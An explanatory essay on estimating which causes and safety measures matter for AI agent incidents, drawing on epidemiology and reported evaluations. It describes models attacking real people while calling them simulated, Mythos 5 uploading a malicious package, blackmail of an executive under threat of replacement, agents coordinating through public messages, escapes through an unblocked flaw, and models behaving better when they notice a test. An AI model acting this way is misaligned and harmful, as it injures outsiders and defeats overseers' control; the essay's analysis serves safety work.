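Testing every combination of the 16 clarifications would mean running 65,536 of them, so selecting clarifications at random is a sensible substitute. For models whose attack rate fell as clarifications accumulated, a statistical model could use the random selection to estimate which clarifications made the difference. This is not possible for Mythos 5, because its attack rate did not fall.

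All these figures also depend on where the replays started, which was after the agent had chosen its target, opened an account and made a first attempt. The 88% is the share of *continued* attacks that the order would have prevented at that point. It is weak evidence of how many of the 43 Mythos 5 runs would have gone wrong if the order had been in the original instructions, where it might have been more or less effective.

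### Was the model's mistaken belief a cause?

In separate runs, Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the model at the same point and asked it direct questions. Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it went on attacking when it had the same information and was left to its task.

This is strong evidence against simple misunderstanding. Information that changed the model's answers did not change its actions, so whatever produces the answers doesn't seem to control the attack. Five other models also attacked in situations where they said the attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording, because when the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three of them: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

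The mistaken belief may have been partly an effect of the attack. As Mythos 5 proceeded, it stated more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. An AI classifier examined what the model had observed during 25 of these replays and judged that the new evidence pointed against a connection with the exercise in 18, was neutral in 6, and pointed towards one in 1. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue.

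Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions. The replays support the motivated reasoning claim much better than the claim about training, since the researchers had no access to the training process. An investigator who read only the original transcript would probably list "believed the target was simulated" as a cause, but removing that belief might not have prevented the incident.

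### Changing the model

The model is also a factor, and one of the easiest to change. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 invented security exercises, in which an AI simulator again supplied the surroundings. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
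| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would prevent more than 99% of the attempts in these exercises, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had fixed 99% of the problem. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 considered whether it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Their good behaviour might depend on noticing the test, and the researchers say they can't separate this explanation from a real improvement.

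The zero for GPT-5.5 is ambiguous in another way. When that model held back, the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, such as difficulty setting up an attack, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A zero that depends on practical obstacles could rise if someone removes them or a more capable model gets past them.

### Anthropic's four incidents

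Anthropic had similar trouble in its own tests. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

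In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often referred to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation after running replays, which it calls resampling. Investigators restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript and edited the evidence it could see.

The same kind of edit affected the models quite differently. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company but had assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack reduced its attack rate considerably, so missing information about authorisation was a cause of Opus 4.7's behaviour.

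In a third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. In most replays it carried on, so the fact that it stopped seems to have been largely luck. A postmortem based on the original transcript would reasonably have credited the model's caution, because even a complete transcript of one run can't show how often the model would stop.

In another replay, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions from the incident, without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. Something in the accumulated context, quite possibly the unfinished task, had changed how the model interpreted the same evidence.

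The operational explanation still holds despite these findings. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which gives the misconfiguration a share of 100%. The July and September explanations describe two components of the same sufficient cause. In July, the company mistakenly treated the first as a reason to doubt the second.

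It also checked which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. The absence of the filters therefore has a share of 100%, and the absence of the classifiers has a share of 67%. Such figures are a little optimistic because they assume that a blocked agent gives up, while the agents that cause these incidents are persistent.

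Anthropic also searched for the cause in training but found no single root cause, although adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. If the simulation is fair, whatever changed between the models would prevent (80 − 30)/80, or about 63%, of such actions.

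Anthropic's assessment of the UK AISI test appeared on the same day as the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, and also examined what Mythos 5's behaviour reveals about the model's alignment. The two teams did their own analyses but shared findings as they worked, so agreement between them isn't quite independent confirmation. METR, an outside evaluator, is better placed to provide that. UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts of its incident, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own four incidents, with access to staff who may share confidential information.

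### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

A factorial design works best when researchers choose the factors in advance. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions gave AI models control of a fictional company's email and an opportunity to blackmail an executive. They varied two possible motives: whether the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and whether the executive planned to replace the model.

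Blackmail nearly disappeared when neither motive was present, so the joint fraction is close to 100%. Removing the goal conflict while keeping the threat of replacement made blackmail much less common but did not end it. Across their experiments, Lynch and colleagues found that either motive could be enough to produce harmful behaviour.

Removing only one motive would prevent many incidents but leave others, because in some runs both motives are needed to produce the incident and in others either one is enough. A developer who read only the first result might remove just the motive that was easier to remove.

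### When one agent's behaviour spreads to others

The sessions in the UK AISI test were not independent, although every calculation so far has treated them as if they were. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. The ten bad runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be, and Mythos 5's rate of 21% may partly reflect one early run that made later ones easier.

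Another agent's behaviour can have an attributable fraction, like any other factor. Suppose that in a large network of agents, 40% of those with a cheating neighbour cheat on their own tasks, compared with 2% of the rest. If the whole difference is causal, the neighbours' cheating accounts for (40 − 2)/40, or 95%, of the cheating in the first group.

Contagion can make an ordinary attributable fraction far too low. Imagine 200 agents, half of which have a badly worded instruction that tempts them to cheat. Ten of those agents cheat because of it. For each of these cheats, one more agent in each half copies it:

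| | Cheat because of the instruction | Copy another agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents with the instruction | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 agents without it | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A better instruction would prevent all 30 cases of cheating, because without the first ten there would be nothing to copy. Someone who compares the two halves would expect it to prevent only 10, or 33%, because they would take 10 per 100 as the natural rate of cheating. Epidemiologists face the same problem with vaccines, which also protect unvaccinated people.

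Contagion also makes results look more certain than they are. If agents work in teams of ten and the correlation between teammates' outcomes is 0.4, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 times as large as for independent agents. A thousand agents then provide about as much information as 217 independent ones. Assigning whole teams to each condition and keeping the teams apart fixes both problems. If a company instead randomises individual agents that share a message board, adding more agents will not correct the result.

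### The search for one decisive error

Researchers have also tried to identify which agent in a team made the mistake that ruined a task, and at which step. Zhang and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The *decisive error* is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%.

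Applying the definition amounts to replaying the incident with one step changed, but the definition is flawed because it allows only one answer. Suppose one agent writes a command that deletes the wrong folder and a second agent, whose job is to check commands, approves it. Correcting either step would save the folder, so both errors are decisive, and the first agent is blamed under the rule only because it acted first. If the company can't improve that agent but can easily improve the checker, the benchmark's answer points to the wrong repair.

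When errors are redundant, as when two agents would each have deleted the only backup, no step meets the definition of decisive. Some of the poor scores may come from forcing such cases into one label, although identifying a step in a long log is hard even when there is only one right answer.

Automated attribution could still help investigators choose which steps to change in a replay. A 200-step log has far too many to change one by one, but if a method suggested five plausible steps, investigators could use a factorial design to test all 32 combinations. The replays could then show how the steps combined.

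### Models that notice the test

A replay accurately estimates how often a behavior occurs only if the model acts as it would have in the original situation. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the scenario was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the entire difference, but the difference is too large to ignore.

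The bias can go in either direction. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave unusually well, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in an attack and behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 exercises that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their main analysis of the replays because of such suspicions.

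They don't think a model's talk of simulation excuses its behaviour, though. Mythos 5 called real people simulated during the original incident, and OpenAI has found models talking about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Some awareness of being tested is tolerable in comparisons between conditions if it is equally common in each. It becomes a confounder when the factor under study also makes the test easier to notice, as a long list of reassurances that everything is real might well do.

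### Situations that nobody can rebuild

The coding-agent company can restore a user's files and run the session again, but UK AISI could not restore the internet to its state in July 2026. It had worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there, and it could not ask the maintainer to face the attack again. The simulated responses of people and websites were therefore guesses. These guesses have little effect on whether the model takes the next step, but they could have a large effect after 40 turns.

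Developers also withdraw old models, and replaying an incident with the successor tests a different model, as the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows. Being able to replay an incident requires keeping the exact model and a copy of the environment, including the settings that control the random draws. Outside investigators usually have none of these.

### Rare events need a great many runs

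To compare two rates, the number of runs needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. UK AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs. Detecting a change that halves this to 4% would take about 550 runs in each group, or 1,100 altogether, when the whole original test had 122.

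The coding agent's incidents are much rarer. In sessions without a confirmation step, narrowing permissions reduces the rate from 12 to 2 per 10,000. Detecting even this large relative reduction would take about 11,000 runs in each group. Testing whether the two factors act together, using the first test described earlier, would take about 22,000 runs in each of four groups, or 88,000 in total.

The practical solution is to start replays late, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. If the company begins each replay just before the agent chooses what to delete, the rate might be 60% instead of 0.12%, and a few dozen runs per group may be enough. But late replays miss any effect a factor has before the replay starts. For example, broad permissions might encourage users to give the agent riskier jobs. To measure that effect, the company would have to assign permissions at random before users choose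 their tasks.

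## Which safety measure should come first?

The coding-agent company has time for one change this month. Narrowing the agent's permissions would prevent 14 of its 27 monthly incidents, and adding a confirmation step would prevent 11. But these figures are for removing a factor completely, and a real measure usually removes only part of it. Measures also differ in cost, and their effects depend on what the company has already changed.

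### Removing part of a factor

The *potential impact fraction* is the share of incidents that a realistic, partial reduction of a factor would prevent. Popova, Patra and Rehm (2009), in *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, give a general formula. When sessions fall into a few groups, it becomes

potential impact fraction = (Σ pᵢRᵢ − Σ p′ᵢRᵢ) / Σ pᵢRᵢ

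where Rᵢ is the incident rate in group *i*, pᵢ is the group's present share of sessions, and p′ᵢ is its share once the measure is in place. If the measure removes the factor everywhere, the result is the ordinary attributable fraction.

Suppose that narrowing reaches only half the sessions with broad permissions, because the other users need the access for their work:

| Factors present | Incidents per 10,000 sessions | Share of sessions now | Share afterwards |
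|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Broad permissions only | 3 | 20% | 10% |
| No confirmation step only | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| Both | 12 | 10% | 5% |
| Average rate | | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The potential impact fraction is (2.7 − 2.0)/2.7, or 26%, so the measure prevents 7 incidents a month instead of 14.

Even the estimate of 7 prevented incidents holds only if the half of sessions that the change reaches is typical. If the change is voluntary, those 15,000 sessions might all belong to careful users who already have a confirmation step, and narrowing their permissions would prevent only 3 incidents. If the company instead starts by narrowing permissions in the 10,000 sessions that lack the step, it prevents 10 incidents by changing a third of the sessions with broad permissions.

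A factor can account for far more harm than measures against it would prevent. Popova and colleagues attributed 1,408,252 days of hospital care in Canada in 2002 to tobacco. In their model, a 10% price rise, counselling, nicotine replacement and advice from doctors would together have prevented 33,307 of those days, or 2.4%. One reason is that each measure changes few people's behaviour. A 10% price rise, for example, reduces the number of smokers by about 2%.

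Another reason is that smokers who quit keep part of their added risk. In the figures that Popova and colleagues used, men who smoked had 13 times the lung cancer risk of men who had never smoked, and men who had quit had 6.75 times the risk, so quitting removes only about half of the excess. As Ferguson and colleagues note, an attributable fraction describes a population in which the factor was *always* absent. Similarly, a company that narrows permissions for new sessions may leave old, powerful access tokens on its users' machines, like the one the agent found in the PocketOS case. It would have to cancel those tokens as well to get the full benefit.

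### Cost and order

Suppose that narrowing permissions everywhere costs 8 units of engineering time and adding the confirmation step costs 4:

| | Narrow the permissions | Add a confirmation step |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 8 | 4 |
| Average share of the incidents | 10 | 7 |
| Incidents prevented if done first | 14 | 11 |
| Incidents prevented per unit, if done first | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Incidents prevented if done second | 6 | 3 |
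| Incidents prevented per unit, if done second | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The confirmation step prevents by far the most incidents per unit of cost, although permissions rank first by average shares, which add up to the total.

The ranking reverses again if the budget is exactly 8 units. Adding the confirmation step prevents 11 incidents and leaves 4 units, which is too little to narrow the permissions as well. Spending all 8 units on narrowing the permissions prevents 14.

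If the company can build both measures and only has to decide which comes first, it should start with the one that takes less work per incident prevented. Building the confirmation step first prevents 11 incidents a month during the 8 units of work on permissions. Building permissions first prevents 14 a month, but only during the 4 units of work on the step. Since 8 × 11 is more than 4 × 14, the step should come first.

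Once the step is in place, permissions account for 6 of the remaining 16 incidents. A manager who still relied on the original figure of 14 would greatly overestimate the benefit of narrowing permissions. If narrowing reached only half the sessions, it would prevent 3 incidents. At that point the company should look for other measures that prevent more than 0.75 incidents per unit.

Some of the best safety measures may not address any cause on the list. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that people can lose the excess risk from an exposure while remaining exposed. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works this way, since an agent with too much access can still order a deletion, but the user has two days to cancel it. If such a delay cost the coding-agent company 6 units and saved the files in 20 of the 27 cases, it would be better value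 than either of the other measures. It could also help with some of the ten incidents that neither factor explains.

### Taking the best next measure

With a longer list of measures, an obvious approach is to choose the one that prevents the most incidents, recalculate, choose the best of the rest, and so on. Computer scientists call this a *greedy* rule. It works well when each incident could happen only if all of its causes were present.

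Each measure then covers a certain set of incidents, and a second measure adds only those that the first did not cover. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, call this property diminishing returns, or *submodularity*. If f(S) is the number of incidents that a set of measures S prevents, and T contains everything in S and possibly more, then for any further measure *x*

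f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T)

For the coding agent, narrowing permissions prevents 14 incidents when no other measure is in place, but only 6 additional incidents when the confirmation step is already in place.

When all measures cost the same, the greedy rule prevents at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the incidents that the best set of the same size would prevent. Suppose the best set of *k* measures prevents N incidents. Because returns diminish, at least one of those measures must close at least 1/*k* of the gap between the current total and N. The greedy rule closes at least that share at every step, so after *k* steps at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e. According to *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021), no method that has to look up the value of one combination after another can guarantee more in a practical amount of computing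 time.

The greedy rule can go slightly wrong. For example, suppose a team can afford two of three equally expensive measures. Measure A would prevent 10 incidents, and B and C would prevent 9 each. B and C have no incidents in common, but B would prevent 5 of A's 10 and C would prevent the other 5. Under the greedy rule, the team would pick A first and then prevent only 4 more incidents with B or C, for a total of 14. Choosing B and C would prevent 18.

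The guarantee also requires that no measure causes incidents and that the company knows what each measure would prevent. The second condition is much harder to meet.

When costs differ, the natural version of the rule ranks measures by incidents prevented per unit of cost, but this can fail badly. Suppose a team has a budget of 100 units. A large measure costs all 100 and prevents 100 incidents, while a small one costs 1 and prevents 2. The team buys the small one first because it has the better ratio. That leaves 99 units, too few for the large one, so the team prevents 2 incidents instead of 100. The budget of exactly 8 is a mild case of the same problem.

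The standard fix is to compare the rule's result with the best single measure the budget allows, and choose whichever prevents more. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, proved that this method always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible result, and that no higher guarantee is possible for it. When a measure doesn't fit the remaining budget, the team should skip it and continue down the list, because stopping there lowers the guarantee to 36%. The worst case can occur only if the rule misses a measure that costs about 44% of the budget or more, so it is of little concern to a team choosing among many small measures.

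Most teams can do better than any of these rules by checking every combination of measures. Twelve measures have only 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check in an instant. The greedy rule is more useful as a habit of choosing one measure and then recalculating before choosing the next, because the earlier ranking may no longer hold.

### When only a bundle works

Choosing the best next measure fails when causes are redundant. In the sessions with the two redundant software faults, repairing either fault alone would prevent no incidents, so a team that chooses this way works on something else, even though repairing both would prevent all 10.

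Dutta and colleagues describe the *submodularity ratio*, which measures this danger. It is the sum of what several measures achieve separately, divided by what they achieve together, at its lowest value over all possible groups and starting points. With diminishing returns, the ratio is 1. In the sessions with both faults, it is 0/10, or 0. Over all sessions, each repair alone prevents 20 incidents and the pair prevents 50, so the ratio is 40/50, or 0.8.

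*Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) gives a formula for the greedy rule's guarantee when costs are equal. In its least favourable form, the guarantee is about 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is the ratio. A ratio of 0.8 lowers it from 63% to 55%, and a ratio of zero leaves no guarantee. The paper also constructs cases where the greedy rule does exactly as badly as the formula allows, so a better proof couldn't improve the formula.

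The company should list the two repairs together as a single measure. If each repair costs 3 units, the pair prevents 10 incidents for 6 units, or 1.7 per unit, nearly as good as narrowing the permissions. The company should then pay for both repairs or neither, because one alone prevents no incidents in those sessions.

It is hard to know which bundles of measures to consider, because ten measures form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many to test one after another on a live system. A fault tree can narrow the search, since redundant causes meet at an OR gate. A repair that unexpectedly fails can also narrow it, as when OpenAI blocked one flaw in July 2026 and its agents escaped through another. Removing the package software altogether in effect combined several measures.

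### Do causal shares predict prevention?

Some epidemiologists doubt that attributable fractions can guide prevention. In *Thinking about Causation*, Cox (2021) uses the example of a cascade of dominoes to argue that these fractions often fail to predict how many cases a measure would prevent, because the calculation leaves out the causal mechanism.

Imagine a row of dominoes that rings a bell when the last one falls. An observer notes that the bell has rung every time the red domino fell, and at no other time, so by association 100% of the ringing is attributable to the red domino. The observer's records would be the same whether the red domino stands in the row or stands to one side and gets knocked over by its neighbour, but removing it would silence the bell only if it stands in the row.

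Cox adds in *Toward practical causal epidemiology* (2021) that such attributions have led to wrong predictions and ineffective recommendations. Cox proposes modelling the network of mechanisms instead, typically with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities under every combination of its causes.

This objection is serious for fractions that come from comparing users who chose their own settings, but much weaker against an experiment. Someone who doesn't understand the layout can still remove the red domino, push the first one, and see whether the bell rings. An AI company can run the same kind of experiment by assigning permissions at random.

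But the experiment answers the question only for that layout. Cox's point matters especially for AI agents, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, so a measure can change the mechanism it was meant to interrupt. The flaw OpenAI blocked was a necessary cause of the earlier escapes, but its share was a poor guide to what blocking it would achieve. An experiment would reveal this only if it ran long enough for the agents to find another way out.

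*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* warns that picturing an accident as a single line of dominoes makes it hard to consider several causes acting at once. In its example, similar packaging, a switched bed and stress might all contribute to a medication error. A mechanism drawn as one chain could therefore mislead a company as badly as a share with no mechanism.

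Levine objects that an attributable fraction has no clear meaning for prevention until somebody names the measure. Reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently than reducing it by liposuction, and the fraction of deaths attributable to obesity need not match either effect. "Narrowing permissions" is just as vague. The company could remove the agent's right to delete files, confine it to one project, or make users approve each request for more access, which might train them to approve everything.

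A factor's share also grows when someone defines the factor more broadly. Levine notes that if being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100%. If the company counted any ability to change files as "broad permissions", that factor's share of destroyed files would also rise to nearly 100%, but the engineers would learn nothing about what to change.

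Ferguson and O'Connell consider attributable fractions important for ranking risk factors as targets for intervention, but Levine warns against such rankings when no intervention is available or proposed. *Handling time-dependent exposures and confounders when estimating attributable fractions* (2020), a paper on infections caught in intensive care, suggests a use that both sides could accept. The fraction is an upper limit on what imperfect interventions can achieve, even if no perfect one will ever exist.

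The fractions are therefore more useful for ruling out measures than for choosing among them. If a factor accounts for 5% of the coding agent's incidents, removing it completely would prevent 1.4 incidents a month, so a measure against it that costs 8 units can't compete with the others, however well it works. The limit has two exceptions: a measure may also work in ways unrelated to the factor, and a redundant cause may have a share of zero even though removing it together with other causes is worthwhile. The right limit for removing causes together is their joint fraction.

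### Spending in proportion to causes

Instead of ranking the measures, a manager might divide the budget in proportion to the causal shares. Similarly, the "fair-share principle" in health research, associated with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, holds that each disease should receive research money in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside differences in tractability.

*On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) criticises the principle partly because of the statistics behind it. The Global Burden of Disease study, which supplies most of the estimates, attributes each death to one cause so that the shares add up to 100%. By convention, the death of someone with both HIV and tuberculosis counts entirely towards HIV, so it adds nothing to the case for better antibiotics, even though an antibiotic might have prevented it.

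The single cause is also "close to the body", such as an infection or a diseased organ. Smoking and poverty get no share of their own, so the principle favours biomedical research over public health. An incident database that records the agent's last command as the cause has the same bias, and would direct money towards work on the model and away from work on permissions.

Even perfectly accurate shares don't account for the resources each measure needs. Suppose the coding-agent company has 12 units, exactly enough for both measures, and divides them 10 to 7 according to the average shares. The permissions team gets 7.1 units but needs 8, so it can't finish. The confirmation team gets 4.9 units and needs only 4. With only the confirmation measure in place, the company prevents 11 incidents instead of 17.

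Separate budgets can also lead several funds to pay for the same measure, or none of them to. Wang warns that this could happen with research on helping people to stop smoking, which could reduce lung cancer, oesophageal cancer and heart disease. It could also happen with a delay on deletions in a company that has one team for permissions and another for the model.

Supporters of the principle can reply that it exposes gross neglect. It arose from the finding that less than 10% of the world's spending on health research went to conditions responsible for 90% of the disease burden. Wang is also concerned about this imbalance. She suggests keeping the principle as a starting point for discussion and drawing up parallel lists of causes, some of them including smoking and education.

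That seems right for AI as well. If a company traces half its incidents to permissions and has nobody working on them, the mismatch deserves an explanation, whatever the exact share. There may be a good one, such as the lack of an affordable measure. More lists would reveal overlooked causes, but the company couldn't use them to work out how to divide 12 units.

### When the other causes change

The effect of a safety measure depends on how common the other factors are that combine with the one it targets. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) shows that the preventable or attributable fraction for a whole population is a weighted average over its subgroups, with weights that depend on how common those other factors are.

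In the coding-agent example, a third of the 30,000 sessions with broad permissions also lack a confirmation step, and narrowing permissions prevents 14 incidents. Narrowing would prevent 30 incidents if a new "full autonomy" setting removed the step from all 30,000 sessions, and 6 if every session had the step, even though permissions would work the same way in each case.

Partners of this kind change slowly in public health, where smoking rates take decades to fall. An AI company can change a default setting for every user overnight, or replace the model. In the invented security exercises described earlier, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. A filter that blocked nine in ten attempts would have stopped 54 attempts per 100 runs with Mythos 5 and about 0.3 per 100 with Mythos 5.1.

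This is a reason to store the rates for each combination of factors instead of the shares. When a setting becomes more common, the company can put the new session counts into the same table and recalculate. When the model changes, the company has to measure the rates again. A measure that limits the damage whatever the model does, such as separate databases, is less affected by such changes than one designed around a particular model's behavior.

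### Severity

All the rankings so far treat incidents as equally bad. Wang gives a medical example of how this can hide differences in severity. In 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's lost healthy years, while malaria and tuberculosis caused 3.8%. The fair-share principle would give the two groups similar amounts, although a typical case of malaria is far worse than a typical case of back pain. The philosopher Joseph Millum would give extra weight to severe conditions, but someone would have to decide how much.

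For the coding agent, making an incident less severe also counts as prevention. Suppose the user loses ten days of work to an incident when the agent has broad permissions and two days when it doesn't. The 27 incidents then take up 198 days a month. Narrowing permissions prevents 14 of the ten-day incidents and turns the other four into two-day incidents, a benefit that a count of prevented incidents would leave out. The total saving is 140 + 32 = 172 days, or 21.5 per unit of cost.

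The confirmation step saves 94 days, or 23.5 per unit. It still comes first, but its lead has shrunk from 57% to 9%. A small error in the cost estimates could now reverse the order.

### Is another experiment worth the wait?

The rates are uncertain too. If incidents occur independently, one month of data is consistent with narrowing permissions preventing about 5 to 23 incidents and the confirmation step preventing about 3 to 19. Without other information, there is about an 85% chance that the confirmation step really prevents more incidents per unit.

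Collecting more data first is probably not worth the delay. The company with exactly 8 units, for example, prefers permissions because they prevent 14 incidents a month, against 11 for the alternative. This choice has roughly a one in four chance of being wrong, but the error would usually be small. Averaged over all the possibilities, knowing the true rates would prevent only about 0.8 more incidents a month. Waiting a month for data would allow about 14 incidents that permissions would have prevented, so even a perfect study would take a year and a half to make up for that month.

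The company can avoid the delay by introducing the measure in stages, in random order. If it narrows permissions in a random half of the relevant sessions, it prevents 7 incidents in the first month and can properly compare the two halves, with about 2 incidents expected in the half with narrowed permissions and 9 in the other.

An experiment is more valuable when it is easy to run and its result could completely change the plan. For example, testing the combination missing from the replays of Mythos 5's attack would show whether a developer needs one measure or a bundle of two. Tests of suspected redundant causes are valuable too, because without them the developer may never consider the bundle.

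### A procedure for teams with few rates

Many teams have a few dozen incident records and no reliable count of ordinary sessions. They can still choose sensibly:

1. **Collect the incidents, including those that no monitor caught.** Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. For each one, the team should keep the agent's actions, its permissions, any change to the task, and who approved what.
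2. **List measures before ranking causes.** The list should include measures that limit the damage, such as backups and delays, and should give the cost and likely reach of each.
3. **Make a table with a row for each incident and a column for each measure.** In every cell, the team writes whether the measure would have prevented the incident: yes, no or unsure. The presence of a factor isn't enough for a yes, because some of those incidents would have happened without it.
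4. **Ask what the agent would probably have done next.** If another route was open, the answer for the single measure becomes no, and the measures that close both routes get a column together.
5. **Add up the yeses, weighted by severity and reach, and divide by cost.** The team should compare the result with the best single measure it can afford or, with a dozen measures or fewer, check every combination.
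6. **Repeat the count with every "unsure" as a yes for the leading measure's rivals and a no for the leader.** If the leader still wins, the team can go ahead. If it loses, the unsure incidents are the ones to replay.
7. **Introduce the measure to a random half of users first, if delaying it for the others is acceptable.** Then the team should cross out the incidents it would have prevented and count again.

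The table covers only incidents the team has already had. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains too little about safeguards to fill in the table's yes-or-no entries. But they are using its records as starting points for test scenarios, and a team can do the same to check whether its preferred measure would also stop failures that have so far happened only to others.

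## Which existing safeguards must not be weakened?

A team that chooses safety measures by reviewing past incidents learns little about its existing safeguards. Incident records contain only failures, so a safeguard that works rarely appears in them and can look unnecessary. For example, a workaround at Anthropic seemed unnecessary until engineers removed it and exposed the compiler bug it had been hiding.

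### What a safeguard already prevents

The *prevented fraction* is the counterpart of the attributable fraction for something that protects people, such as a vaccine. *Maternal influenza vaccine strategies in Kenya* defines it as the share of the outcomes expected without vaccination that vaccination averts. For sessions that have a safeguard, the formula is

prevented fraction among the protected = (R₀ − R₁) / R₀

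where R₁ is their incident rate and R₀ is the rate the same sessions would have had without the safeguard. A vaccine's efficacy is a prevented fraction of this kind. Unlike an attributable fraction, it is a share of the incidents that would have happened, many of which are in nobody's records.

In the coding-agent example, 70,000 of the 100,000 monthly sessions have a confirmation step, and they had 11 incidents. Without the step, 50,000 of them would have had a rate of 2 per 10,000 instead of 1, and the other 20,000 a rate of 12 instead of 3, which makes 34 incidents. The step therefore prevents 23 of 34, or 68%. The same calculation for all sessions gives:

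| Sessions with a confirmation step | Incidents per month |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 70%, as now | 27 |
| All | 16 |

The prevented fraction in the population is 23/50, or 46%. Extending the step to the remaining sessions would prevent another 11 of the present 27 incidents, or 41%. This is the *preventable* fraction, which Gonçalves and Suzuki note is the attributable fraction of lacking the protection. So the step already prevents about twice as many incidents as extending it would. Someone reading the incident log might conclude the opposite, because it lists the 11 deletions that happened despite the step and none of the 23 that the step prevented.

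R₀, the incident rate that protected sessions would have had without the safeguard, is especially hard to estimate because companies tend to put safeguards where the danger is greatest. Suppose sessions with a filter have 6 incidents per 10,000 and sessions without it have 4, but the filtered sessions would have had 18 without the filter. The true prevented fraction is (18 − 6)/18, or 67%. Someone who used the unfiltered sessions for comparison would get (4 − 6)/4, or −50%, and might remove the filter because it seemed to cause incidents. Yamada and Kuroki (2017), in *Counterfactual-Based Prevented and Preventable Proportions*, warn that most formulas in practical use give a true proportion only under further assumptions, and that the results can fall outside 0 to 1.

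### Improving a component or keeping it

Nuclear engineers have standard measures that separate the value of improving a component from the value of keeping it. They build a model of the plant, called a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often failures would combine to damage the reactor core. They can then change one component in the model and recalculate. If R is the present risk, R⁻ the risk if the component never failed, and R⁺ the risk if it always failed, then

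Fussell–Vesely importance = (R − R⁻) / R

risk reduction worth = R / R⁻

risk achievement worth = R⁺ / R

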